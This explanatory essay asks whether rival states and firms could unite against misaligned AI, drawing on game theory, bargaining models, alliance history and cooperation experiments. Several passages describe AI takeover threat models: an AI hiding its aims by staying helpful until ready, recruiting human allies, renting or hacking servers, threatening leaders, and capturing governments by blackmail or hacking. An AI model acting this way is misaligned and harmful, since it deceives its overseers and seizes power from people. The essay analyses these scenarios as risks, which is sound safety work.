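# Can a divided humanity defend itself against AI? Rival states and firms as a barrier to united defense

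## What would a united human defense against AI require?

Arguments about the danger of advanced AI usually treat humanity as a single party that builds the system, loses control of it, and then fights back or negotiates. The danger is misaligned AI, which pursues goals that its makers and the people affected did not intend and would reject. In a united defense, humans would act together to prevent, contain, resist or bargain with such a system. But humans act through competing states, companies and factions, some of which may gain from building a dangerous AI, tolerating it or taking its side.

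The question of unity comes from a comparison with animals. In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo attributes human control over other species to intelligence, which lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems overtake people at these tasks and do not want to obey humans, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Big Think's *We Need to Create a Skynet that Shares Our Goals* uses the example of gorillas, which could save themselves only by uniting against humans but are unable to do so.

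An obvious objection is that humans, unlike gorillas, can see a threat coming years ahead, write treaties and make offers. Katja Grace (2023) argues that people do not trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them, rather than because ants have nothing people want, which is the usual explanation. By her rough estimate, a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food, but nobody can tell the ants what the job is or what it pays. AI systems can communicate with people, so this obstacle to trade would not apply, although Grace grants that humans may one day have less to offer an AI than ants could offer humans.

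Humans plan and bargain in particular groups, often against each other. According to *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), humanity is "not a coherent decision-making agent with a unified utility function", meaning that it has no single consistent ranking of outcomes to act on. On this account, even nuclear deterrence was never joint action for a shared interest. Humans could negotiate with an AI, whereas a gorilla troop cannot negotiate with loggers, so the fate of animals under human power may not foretell ours. But a ministry or a company would do the negotiating, and on its own behalf.

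### Five tasks

A united defense would involve at least five tasks:

1. Agree that there is a danger, closely enough to act on it.
2. Refrain from building or deploying what is dangerous.
3. Contain a system that escapes its makers' control, wherever it is running.
4. Refuse to help it with money, servers, weapons or political cover.
5. Bargain with one voice, if it comes to bargaining, so that the AI cannot settle with one group at the expense of the rest.

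The tasks need different amounts of unity. Agreement can survive many sceptics if they do not run the largest data centers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In that polling, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but few of those Americans train frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time.

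Restraint is harder to achieve, because if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, nearly everyone with the means to do so has to hold back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists AI labs, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities among the independent developers, and none of them can coordinate the rest. A collective refusal to help an AI may be even more fragile, since the AI might need only a handful of helpers.

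Bargaining becomes relevant with an AI that is capable enough to try to seize power but not capable enough to be sure of success. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that such an AI might cooperate if given the option. It could also approach rival states and firms separately, with different offers or threats, to divide them.

Restraint matters during prevention, the period before a dangerous AI exists, while containment and refusing help matter during resistance, the period after. Agreement matters in both periods, and bargaining mostly in the second. During prevention, the danger is still a forecast that people can dispute in good faith, while the profits and military advantages of going ahead seem close. During resistance, unity might come more easily because nearly everyone stands to lose, but the AI can by then hide and pay or threaten people.

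It may also be hard to tell which period one is in. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, discusses this problem in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He suggests that a misaligned AI's best strategy could be to stay helpful and honest and wait while people hand it more and more of their code, economy and trust. Governments could then still be arguing about forecasts after the time for resistance had passed.

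### When division decides the outcome

Division among humans only sometimes affects whether a defense against AI succeeds. Let *U* be the chance that a defense succeeds if humans act together, and *D* the chance if they act as divided as they are. Division lowers the chance of success by *U* minus *D*. This difference is small when a single company can easily switch the AI off, because both chances are close to 1, and when nobody could stop the AI under any arrangement, because both are close to 0. Division defeats the defense in the cases between, where humans would succeed only if they acted together.

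Karnofsky has made the best-known case for the hopeless end of this range. In an essay written before he joined Anthropic, he argued that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined if they coordinated to do so. By defeat he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. His argument does not rely on superintelligence. If the first AI with roughly human abilities were built around 2036, he estimated, the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money, buy more hardware and run more copies. If he is right, unity would not save anyone once that many copies existed and had turned hostile.

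This claim applies to resistance, though. A humanity that could not beat several hundred million hostile AI workers could still decline to create them, so *U* may be high for prevention even where it is near zero for resistance. In that case, division before the AI workers exist is more harmful, because there is no second chance.

I̶t also matters how the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario get their start.

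In his scenarios, the AIs recruit human allies who rent servers and buy property in their own names, threaten political leaders and executives, or strike a deal with a government that then protects them. These moves work against a divided humanity. He also describes routes that need no willing collaborator, such as breaking into other people's servers or faking normal work on a company's own machines, so his claim that AI could defeat a united humanity may hold even without human allies. But his argument seems stronger for humanity as it is now than for a united one.

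By 2025 Karnofsky gave weight to the possibility that AIs at different companies might also have trouble coordinating with each other. 80,000 Hours summarises his view as roughly even odds that things go well, even though humans are handling the matter about as badly as possible. He also thinks partial unity could help a lot, since several responsible companies could use their own AIs to detect and counter rogue ones.

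### Free-riding

In economic terms, safety from misaligned AI is a public good, because it benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. It therefore invites free-riding, which means benefiting while others pay. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each developer gains when others invest in safety and would prefer to leave the expense to them, so total investment falls short even when all developers recognise the benefit.

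Suppose ten companies can each spend $1 million on research that makes everybody's systems safer, and each million spent is worth $300,000 to every one of the ten. Each $1 million then produces $3 million of value for the group, but the company that pays gets back only $300,000 and loses $700,000. So none of them pays, although if all ten did, each would receive $3 million for its $1 million. With twenty companies, the group would forgo even more value, and each company's incentive to pay would be just as weak.

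This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It arises in the example even though nobody is reckless or doubts the danger. The example also doesn't involve an AI race, where arriving first brings a prize and caution takes time. A racer gains ground on a rival rather than saving money as a free-rider does.

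### Two games between two states

Rivalry is easiest to see with only two states, A and B, each of which chooses to develop AI carefully or fast. In the tables below, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are only illustrative. Here is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

And here is a stag hunt:

| | B careful | B fast |
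|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two games differ only in the payoff a state gets from going fast while the other state is careful. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoff is 4, because racing alone wins a prize worth more than joint restraint. In the stag hunt it is 2, perhaps because even a state that races alone runs a serious risk of losing control of what it builds.

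In the prisoner's dilemma, if B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3. That outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, one in which both states are careful and one in which both go fast, and both states prefer the first. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer if everyone stays at his post, but who are each tempted to chase a passing hare.

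Let *p* be A's confidence that B will be careful. In the stag hunt, being careful earns A an average of 3*p*, and going fast earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Being careful is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half, so enough trust solves the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, being careful still earns 3*p*, but going fast earns 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is one point more at every level of trust. Even if A is certain that B will be careful, A earns 4 by going fast and only 3 by being careful.

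*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes the contrast to motives: players in a stag hunt defect because they fear their partner will not cooperate, while players in a prisoner's dilemma also defect out of greed. Trust addresses the fear, but countering the greed requires someone who can change the payoffs, for example by imposing a penalty of more than one point for going fast. If the states play many rounds, the threat of later retaliation can serve as that penalty, but a state that expects the winner to dominate permanently may not expect another round.

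Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that real states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the premises of those who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those premises, they say, a race invites a preemptive attack by the rival, raises the risk of losing control and threatens democracy at home, so each state should prefer that nobody race. They add that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, because the more states prefer joint restraint to joint racing, the less confidence they need that the other side is complying.

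The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Raising the payoff for joint care in the stag hunt from 3 to 10 lowers the necessary confidence from one half to one ninth. But the payoff for misplaced trust matters too. If a careful state expects to be conquered when its rival races, its payoff in that case might be −9 instead of 0. With the other numbers as in the table, it would then need to be about 91% confident in its rival's restraint before holding back. A decisive military advantage, which Katzke and Futerman take as their premise, is the sort of thing that would make that payoff so bad.

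Roussel and colleagues' model allows for both a contest where racing is the only stable outcome and one where trust would be enough to prevent a race. The main factor that moves states from the first to the second is how much harm they believe a loss of control would do to winner and loser alike. The payoffs therefore depend partly on beliefs, which two states may not share.

Karnofsky thinks both tables misdescribe the situation. He believes too many developers do not want to slow down, because they either do not believe in the risk or accept it, and that they would be delighted if a cautious competitor dropped out. Such developers prefer joint racing to joint restraint, so they have no shared loss to escape. This conclusion is convenient for Karnofsky, who works at a company in the race and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, but it could well be true of some developers.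 He also holds that getting the risk really low would take government rules that bind everyone. A developer that sees no danger will not slow down because a rival promises to, or because inspectors confirm that the rival has. It would have to change its mind about the danger or face a rule it could not ignore.

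## Can humanity strike a bargain and keep it?

A treaty between rivals and a settlement with a misaligned AI both depend on parties that can make and keep promises. Such a party needs preferences stable enough to negotiate over, someone entitled to speak for it, and enough power over its members to make them honor the agreement. Most states have these to some degree, but humanity as a whole has very little of any of them.

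### When a group counts as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit wrote a book on whether groups can be agents. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarises their view that social scientists often have good reason to attribute intentions to a group, although group agency has "individualistic" foundations.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, distinguishes acting together from being an agent. In one example, strangers on a beach form a human chain to reach a drowning child. They act jointly, but nothing about the group settles what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change, so there is usually an answer to how it would respond. Humanity looks more like the people on the beach. If states improvised a response to one dangerous AI, a second AI would learn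 little about what they would do next, and it would need to know that before accepting their terms.

Pettit's conditions don't require consensus. Members must knowingly play their parts, but they may do so unwillingly, like a worker whose alternative is starvation. They must also go along with a spokesperson. Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes the idea that a spokesperson's word establishes the group's position rather than reporting one it already had. Nobody has that authority over humanity, including the UN Secretary-General, who can report what states want but can't establish a common position by declaring it.

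A group without a single spokesperson could construct its position by voting. Suppose three states must choose between halting AI development, sharing it (building jointly and dividing the benefits) and racing:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | halt | share | race |
| State B | share | race | halt |
| State C | race | halt | share |

Suppose three states must choose whether to halt AI development, share the technology or race. State A fears losing control above all, so it ranks halting first, sharing second and racing last. B is behind and wants access to the technology, so it ranks sharing first and halting last, because a halt would freeze its disadvantage. C is ahead, so it ranks racing first and sharing last, because it would rather freeze its lead than give it away. Each ranking makes sense, but A and C prefer halting to sharing, A and B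 prefer sharing to racing, and B and C prefer racing to halting. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers some other option to whichever one is chosen. If the states vote first on halting against sharing and then put the winner against racing, they end up racing. If they start with sharing against racing, they end up halting. An AI that disliked the outcome could always find two states that preferred something else.

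Cycles are not inevitable. If C ranked sharing above halting, a majority would prefer sharing to both halting and racing. States also rarely let a majority bind them on matters of survival. If every change needs unanimous consent, the cycle disappears, but the three states stay with whatever they are already doing. If they are already racing, C vetoes both halting and sharing.

### Deals that need approval at home

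Treating each state as one voter overstates its unity. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other and also with the legislators, parties and interest groups at home whose support they need. He cites a remark by John Dunlop, a former US labor secretary, that a deal between two sides usually takes three agreements, one between them and one within each side.

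Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan to pursue 7% growth, and the United States to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out nearly everything they had agreed to. According to Putnam, they could do so because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other countries were demanding. American officials even invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports.

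So internal division can make a deal possible as well as wreck one. A bargain with an AI could find supporters inside governments that officially opposed it, whether its terms were sensible or terrible.

### Why bargains fail

Even two parties with firm preferences and obedient members sometimes fight when a deal would have left both better off. Fearon (1995) asks why in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's answer to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours.

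Suppose humanity and an AI are competing for resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a fifth of the total. Each side then expects 40 from fighting. Any split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than war, so they can bargain over the 20 that war would have destroyed.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties might still fail to reach a bargain they both prefer to war. One is that each side has private information and an incentive to lie about it. Suppose war would destroy 20 of the 100 units at stake. If humanity puts its own chance of winning at 80% and the AI puts its own at 60%, they expect 64 and 48 units from war. These add up to 112, so no division of 100 can satisfy them both. Talking may not resolve the disagreement. Fearon notes that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russia had no reason to believe the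 Japanese if they announced that their forces were better than Russia thought, and explaining how they planned to win could have spoiled the plan. An AI would have the same problem if it proved its strength by revealing the security flaw it meant to exploit.

Goldstein expects such misjudgments to be unusually common between humans and AIs, because there are no earlier wars between them to learn from and an AI's test scores don't translate into its odds of victory. He also thinks some people will refuse to believe an AI could be anything but a docile tool, and so will be certain of winning.

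Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. Sometimes a side cannot make a promise that it will still have reason to keep later, and this can cause a war even when both sides agree about who is stronger.

### How a fast shift in power undoes a deal

Now suppose the resources yield 100 every year, and the winner of a war permanently keeps whatever survives. Humanity has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but a 30% chance next year because the AI will have improved.

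1. If humanity fights now, it expects 70% of 80, or 56 a year.
2. If it makes peace, the most it can get this year is everything, or 100.
3. From next year, the AI could expect 56 a year from war and will accept no less. That leaves humanity at most 44 a year.
4. Over ten years, fighting now brings humanity 560 and peace brings at most 496, so humanity fights.

A permanent split of 60 to humanity and 40 to the AI would have been better for both, since the AI expects only 24 a year from a war now. But the AI cannot credibly promise to accept 40 when it will soon be able to get 56 by force. As Fearon points out, the declining side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack.

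Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a test for patient parties. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by what would survive a war, is larger than what the war would destroy. Here the shift is 40 percentage points and 80 would survive, which gives 32, more than the 20 that war would destroy. A shift of 10 points would give only 8, and peace could hold. This is why Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability and about AIs that improve other AIs, and proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities.

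Some bargains also shift the balance of power themselves. An AI weakens its own position by accepting an off-switch, and humans weaken theirs by letting an AI improve itself. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage in the next dispute.

### When one faction can break another's deal

Fearon and Goldstein treat each side as a single actor. Fearon acknowledges in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, and Goldstein sets aside competition among interest groups within states. Their models therefore show how bargaining could fail even if humanity were more united than it is.

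Even if the AI found a way to bind itself to the 60–40 split, it would still have to trust the humans. Suppose ten states and companies must all comply, each is 95% likely to do so independently of the others, and a single breach leaves the AI with nothing. The chance that all ten comply is about 60%, so the promised 40 is worth about 24 to the AI, no more than war. Humanity could raise its offer to 44, the most it would give up rather than fight, which would be worth about 26 to the AI. With twelve parties, even an offer of 44 is worth less to the AI than war, so it would be right to refuse any deal humanity would offer, even if all twelve were fairly trustworthy.

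A faction can also speed up the shift in power. If one government's peace with an AI depends on limiting the AI's computing power, another government can ruin that peace by renting servers to the AI. The first government can foresee this, so it has reason to fight early or accept poor terms while it still can.

Powell shows how a ruling faction might choose a war that its country would be better off avoiding. To put numbers on his model, suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100, war would destroy a fifth of it, and one state has a 70% chance of winning. That state expects 56 from fighting and could get up to 76 from a settlement. Its ruling faction takes nine-tenths of the state's share while in office and one-tenth otherwise. It has a 40% chance of staying in office after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. The faction then expects about 32 from the best available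 settlement and about 46 from war. A government or company might turn down a settlement with an AI for a similar reason, or accept one that was bad for everybody else.

Human states could fail to bargain with each other before any AI joins the talks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to rival states and concludes that commitment problems in particular raise the risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

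### Would a settlement be worth having?

Matthew Barnett, of the AI training startup Mechanize, is more optimistic. He starts from the same fact as Fearon, that war leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, but he sees no good reason to expect hidden capabilities, unreliable promises or indivisible goods to prevent a deal between humans and AI. Still, he does not think peace is guaranteed. He told one critic that if AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century, he would put the chance of misaligned AI directly causing human extinction at around 5%.

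The critic accepted that negotiation was likely but questioned what humans would get from it. An AI has no selfish reason to concede more for peace than it would lose by getting rid of humanity, which could leave people with much less than they have today. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would take up about 4% of the Earth's land, not counting farmland, which now covers about a third.

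Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, turns the worry about terms into a model. A relationship is mutualistic if it leaves each side better off than it would be without the other, and for humans the comparison is with life before AI. Let *h* be the share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were then. Let *i* be the AI's independence, the fraction of its output it could produce without human help. Let *c* be the cost humans could impose on it if talks failed, as a fraction of its full potential output. If the AI does not care about humans at all, it will agree to leave them above their old level only if

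*h* < (1 − *i*) + *c*

If humans need 10% of resources and the AI can produce 70% of its output alone, there is room for an agreement. Once the AI can produce 95% alone, there is no room unless humans can also threaten losses worth more than 5% of its output. Even a peaceful agreement may leave humans poorer than before.

Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent of humans as it becomes more capable, and that the harm humans can do to it shrinks relative to its output. He also claims that an AI would eventually have to be almost perfectly aligned for mutualism to last, but this assumes that its goals are insatiable. He concedes to Barnett that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm humans who only wanted to consume, but humans who also wanted the power to correct it would still need it to care about them to some degree. If an AI can get all it wants without taking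 anything from humans, they keep what they had. The model therefore gives good reason not to rely on trade alone, but it cannot predict how soon trade would fail or whether AI goals will be insatiable.

Mohseni shows that competition can strip suppliers of their bargaining power. Suppose an AI would pay up to 30 for chips, and either of two identical states could supply them at a cost of 1. The states would undercut each other until the price was close to 1, however badly the AI needed the chips. If they sold jointly, they could hold out for much more. Real suppliers are seldom identical, so they would probably keep some leverage, but a divided humanity could be indispensable to an AI and still be paid almost nothing. In another of Mohseni's examples, a small elite that controls what the AI depends on stays above its old standard of living until the AI is nearly independent. Everyone else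 would fall below theirs much earlier unless the AI were well aligned.

### How division could protect

Humanity's inability to bind itself to an agreement may also have advantages. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to give way can strengthen a bargainer, since there is little point in threatening someone who cannot comply. When Japan's emperor announced his country's surrender in August 1945, most of its forces stopped fighting because they accepted that he spoke for them. Nobody could surrender for all of humanity in this way, so an AI would have to subdue or win over one government after another, and armed groups and individuals could go on resisting after their governments had given in.

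How much humanity's division helps it depends on whether the AI needs people to keep power stations and chip factories running. If it does, scattered resistance harms it. If it doesn't, it has a reason to disarm or kill people, because they cannot make a promise of peace that would make it safe to leave them alone. Uncoordinated resistance may also be weak. Goldstein cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate. Goldstein uses the example to suggest building AIs that would find it hard to act together, but it applies equally well to humans.

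The danger of a single world authority seems to me a stronger argument for division.

If an AI gained control of such a body through blackmail, persuasion or hacking, it would speak with the authority that Pettit's spokesperson has over a group. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of capturing any given government. With one world government, it has a 10% chance of ruling everyone. With ten governments, its chance of capturing all of them is one in ten billion if each capture is independent of the others, but much higher if the same method works on several of them.

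With the same ten governments, the AI has about a 65% chance of capturing at least one. Division therefore protects against an AI that must control nearly everybody, but it helps one that needs only a single government to shelter it or supply it with chips. A coalition that jointly controlled the chip supply would regain the leverage that rival sellers lose by competing with each other, but an AI would also have more reason to capture that coalition than any other body.

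## Does a shared threat make rivals cooperate?

In September 1987 Ronald Reagan told the United Nations General Assembly that he occasionally thought about "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if an alien threat appeared. He then asked whether war was already such an alien force (Reagan Library, 1987). In the same speech he condemned the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan and announced an agreement in principle with Moscow to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. The two governments had cooperated on one shared danger while most of their other disputes continued.

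Rivals with a common interest in stopping a threat don't always combine against it. People who expect humans to unite against AI may well be right that rivals would have such an interest. They reason, much as Reagan did, that an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone except the few who would welcome a catastrophe, whereas in a civil war many people stand to gain from one side's victory. On this view, rivals would have good reason to stop quarrelling and fight the AI once the warning signs appeared.

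### How states respond to a rising power

A state can balance against a rising power by joining others against it or building up its own strength. It can bandwagon, which means joining the rising power for safety or a share of the gains. Or it can pass the buck, which means free-riding by leaving the fighting to others.

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt found that Middle Eastern states between 1955 and 1979 allied against a threatening power (balancing) far more often than they joined it (bandwagoning). He thought states judged threat by a power's nearness, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as its strength. Randall Schweller objected in 1994 that Walt had looked for states that join the stronger side out of fear, when many do it for profit. In 1990, Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder traced buck-passing, or leaving others to confront a threat, to leaders'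 belief that defenders can easily hold out, which makes them think they can let a neighbor take the first blow.

Balance-of-power theory predicts that if one state threatens to dominate the others, enough of them will oppose it to prevent that. Most of the evidence for the theory comes from modern Europe. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, tested it on earlier and non-European systems, and Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, present the case studies at length. The cases include Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Over and over, one power came to dominate, as in China, where Qin had conquered its last rival by 221 BCE.

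Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why threatened states fail to unite. Each state would rather others bore the burden of the alliance. It may be unclear which power is the real danger, and weakening one can help another. A state may also side with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbor it fears more. The rising power can exploit these divisions by making separate offers to individual states. Kaufman and colleagues expect such offers to work best when the rising power is already pulling ahead, which is when the others most need to combine.

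This evidence counts against relying on unity, but it doesn't show that unity is rare, since some coalitions form and then lose. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the balance of power and concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics, but that a weak version of balance-of-power theory might survive. A defense can also succeed without everyone. When Xerxes of Persia invaded Greece in 480 BCE, Thebes sided with him and Argos, an old enemy of Sparta, stayed out. The Greeks still won, though their victory monument names only 31 of their hundreds of cities.

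### The coalition against Hitler

The British Empire, the Soviet Union and the United States were rivals that allied against Nazi Germany, but they took almost nine years after Hitler took power to do so.

Hitler withdrew Germany from the League of Nations in 1933 and announced conscription in March 1935. Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa the next month to oppose further breaches of the peace treaties. In June, Britain made its own naval agreement with Germany, which allowed the Germans a fleet 35% the size of the British one. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October, which soon ended the Stresa front. France and the Soviet Union signed a mutual assistance pact but never agreed on military plans to go with it. At Munich in September 1938, Britain, France and Italy gave Germany the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, without inviting the Czechoslovaks or the Soviets to the talks.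 Poland and Hungary then took other pieces of Czechoslovakia.

Christensen and Snyder interpret these years as a case of buck-passing, in which each large power hoped another would bear the brunt of resisting the threat. Poland and Hungary came closer to what Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit, which means joining the stronger side in the hope of gain.

Britain guaranteed Poland's independence after German troops occupied Prague in March 1939. Talks that summer between Britain, France and the Soviet Union broke down, partly because Poland feared Soviet troops, with good reason, and would not let them cross its territory. On August 23 the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them, and both armies invaded Poland in September. The Soviet Union supplied Germany with oil and grain for nearly two years while Germany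 fought Britain.

Hitler did more than anyone else to create the Allied coalition. He invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declared war on the United States in December, four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In January 1942, 26 governments pledged not to make a separate peace. A year later Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender, partly to reassure Stalin that they would not settle without him. The Soviet Union still stayed out of the war with Japan until August 1945. By the summer of 1948 Soviet forces were blockading their former allies' sectors of Berlin.

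A visible threat was therefore not enough to make these rivals cooperate. Until 1941, several governments could still believe that they would escape the danger on their own, and Stalin was badly wrong to believe it. The coalition still had time to form because the English Channel and the depth of Soviet territory slowed Germany down. Rivals facing a fast-moving AI might not have nine years to form a common defense.

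### Robbers Cave

Social psychologists have tried to create both rivalry and unity from scratch. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, aged about eleven, to a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The researchers, posing as camp staff, split the boys into two groups and kept them apart for about a week, then held a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups burned each other's flags, raided each other's cabins, and threw food when the staff brought them together for meals.

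In the last stage, the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. They blocked the camp's water supply, offered a film that cost more than either group could pay, and pretended a food truck would not start, so all the boys had to pull it with their tug-of-war rope. Hostility faded over several days. After the tournament, less than a tenth of the friends the boys named belonged to the other group. After the joint tasks, the figure was about a third for one group and a quarter for the other.

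A blocked water pipe is a shared problem rather than a shared enemy, though. At an earlier camp, Sherif had united hostile groups against an outside team. This worked for a time, but he disliked the method because it only widened the conflict.

Later critics questioned how much the boys had done by themselves. Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the adults were a third group in the camp, because they set the rules and controlled the prizes. Gina Perry, in *The Lost Boys* (2018), used Sherif's archives to show how far the staff had encouraged the quarrels. She also described a 1953 camp at Middle Grove, New York, which Sherif had abandoned. The boys there had become friends before the staff divided them. They refused to turn on each other, and began to suspect the staff of causing the trouble.

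Experiments at two summer camps cannot settle much about states, but Middle Grove may be the better guide to what would happen if an AI tried to divide people. The boys there had ties before the manipulation began, and those ties helped them notice it. The joint tasks at Robbers Cave also ruled out side deals, since neither group could get water for itself by bargaining with the staff.

### Paying to avoid a catastrophe

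Economists and biologists have used games played for money to test whether a shared threat makes people cooperate. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which students in groups of six were given €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund fell short of €120 at the end, everyone in the group risked losing whatever they had kept.

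When the risk of loss was 90%, players had a strong reason to cooperate. A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20, while one who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep only €4 on average. Yet only five of ten groups reached the target. The other five came close. At a 50% risk, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10% none did.

In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested which kind of uncertainty undermines cooperation in groups of ten trying to prevent a catastrophe. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much they had to contribute to prevent it.

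A follow-up by the same pair varied how much the players knew. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe the design. Each of ten players could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and each player lost €15 if the group bought too few. With a known threshold of 150 chips, safety cost €6 a head. There were ten groups in each version:

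| Chips needed | Groups that avoided the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 80% |
| somewhere from 145 to 155 | 40% |
| somewhere from 140 to 160 | 0% |
| somewhere from 135 to 165 | 0% |
| somewhere from 100 to 200 | 0% |

*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains the pattern using the two games described earlier. When the threshold is known, contributing is worthwhile if enough others will too, much as in a stag hunt, but uncertainty about the threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

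Hurlstone and colleagues' own experiment illustrates why. Six players had $40 each and would lose 90% of what they had left if their combined contributions fell short of a threshold. In one version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $240. Suppose the group has put in $60 and each player has $30 left. One more dollar raises the chance of meeting the threshold by 1 in 240. That is worth about 11 cents to each player and 68 cents to the six together, but a player who keeps the dollar can expect to end up with about 33 cents of it. Each player therefore does better by keeping the dollar, even though contributing it would leave the group better off.

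If players were purely selfish, as the theory assumes, each group would have contributed about $11 in total. Real groups gave $101 on average. Even so, at a threshold of $120, the average of the possible values, only 30% of these groups would have given enough to avoid disaster, compared with 90% of the groups that knew the threshold from the start.

Some groups also received a warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to $84–156, 40% of groups reached $120, compared with 30% without a warning. When it narrowed the range to $108–132, 70% did, although with ten groups in each version, the increase from 30% could have been chance. Even after the narrower warning, only 20% of groups reached $132, which would have guaranteed safety for $22 per person.

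Outside shocks and unknown thresholds reduced cooperation in most of the studies reviewed in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, but the paper also cites one in which uncertainty increased cooperation when two groups faced a dilemma together. Hurlstone and colleagues add that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, so a vague warning of disaster can be better than no warning.

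### Would an AI threat unite people?

Rivals seem most likely to unite against a threat when they can see it, agree on how close it is, expect it to harm them all, and cannot escape it on their own. A misaligned AI would meet some of these conditions better than others.

An openly hostile AI would be as obvious a threat as the German army was in 1941, but one that followed the patient strategy Karnofsky describes would look like a useful product until it was ready to act.

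Agreement is even harder because nobody knows at what level of ability an AI could take over. Governments are therefore in the position of the players who had to guess the threshold. An accident that convinced everyone of the danger, but left them disagreeing about how much further they could safely go, would resemble the less precise of the two warnings. Governments may also disagree about which threat to address first. One that fears a rival's AI more than its own will balance against that rival by building more AI.

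The harm would probably reach everyone eventually, which is the strongest argument for unity. States far from a threat have often been tempted to leave it to others, but distance offers little protection against software. However, a shared threat can be worse for some than for others, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed, and some states may have to give up more than others to unite. *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?* warns that great powers might win each other's cooperation by dropping their objections over places such as Taiwan, Tibet and Ukraine. Governments that expect to be sacrificed in such a deal would have a reason to obstruct it, as Poland did in 1939.

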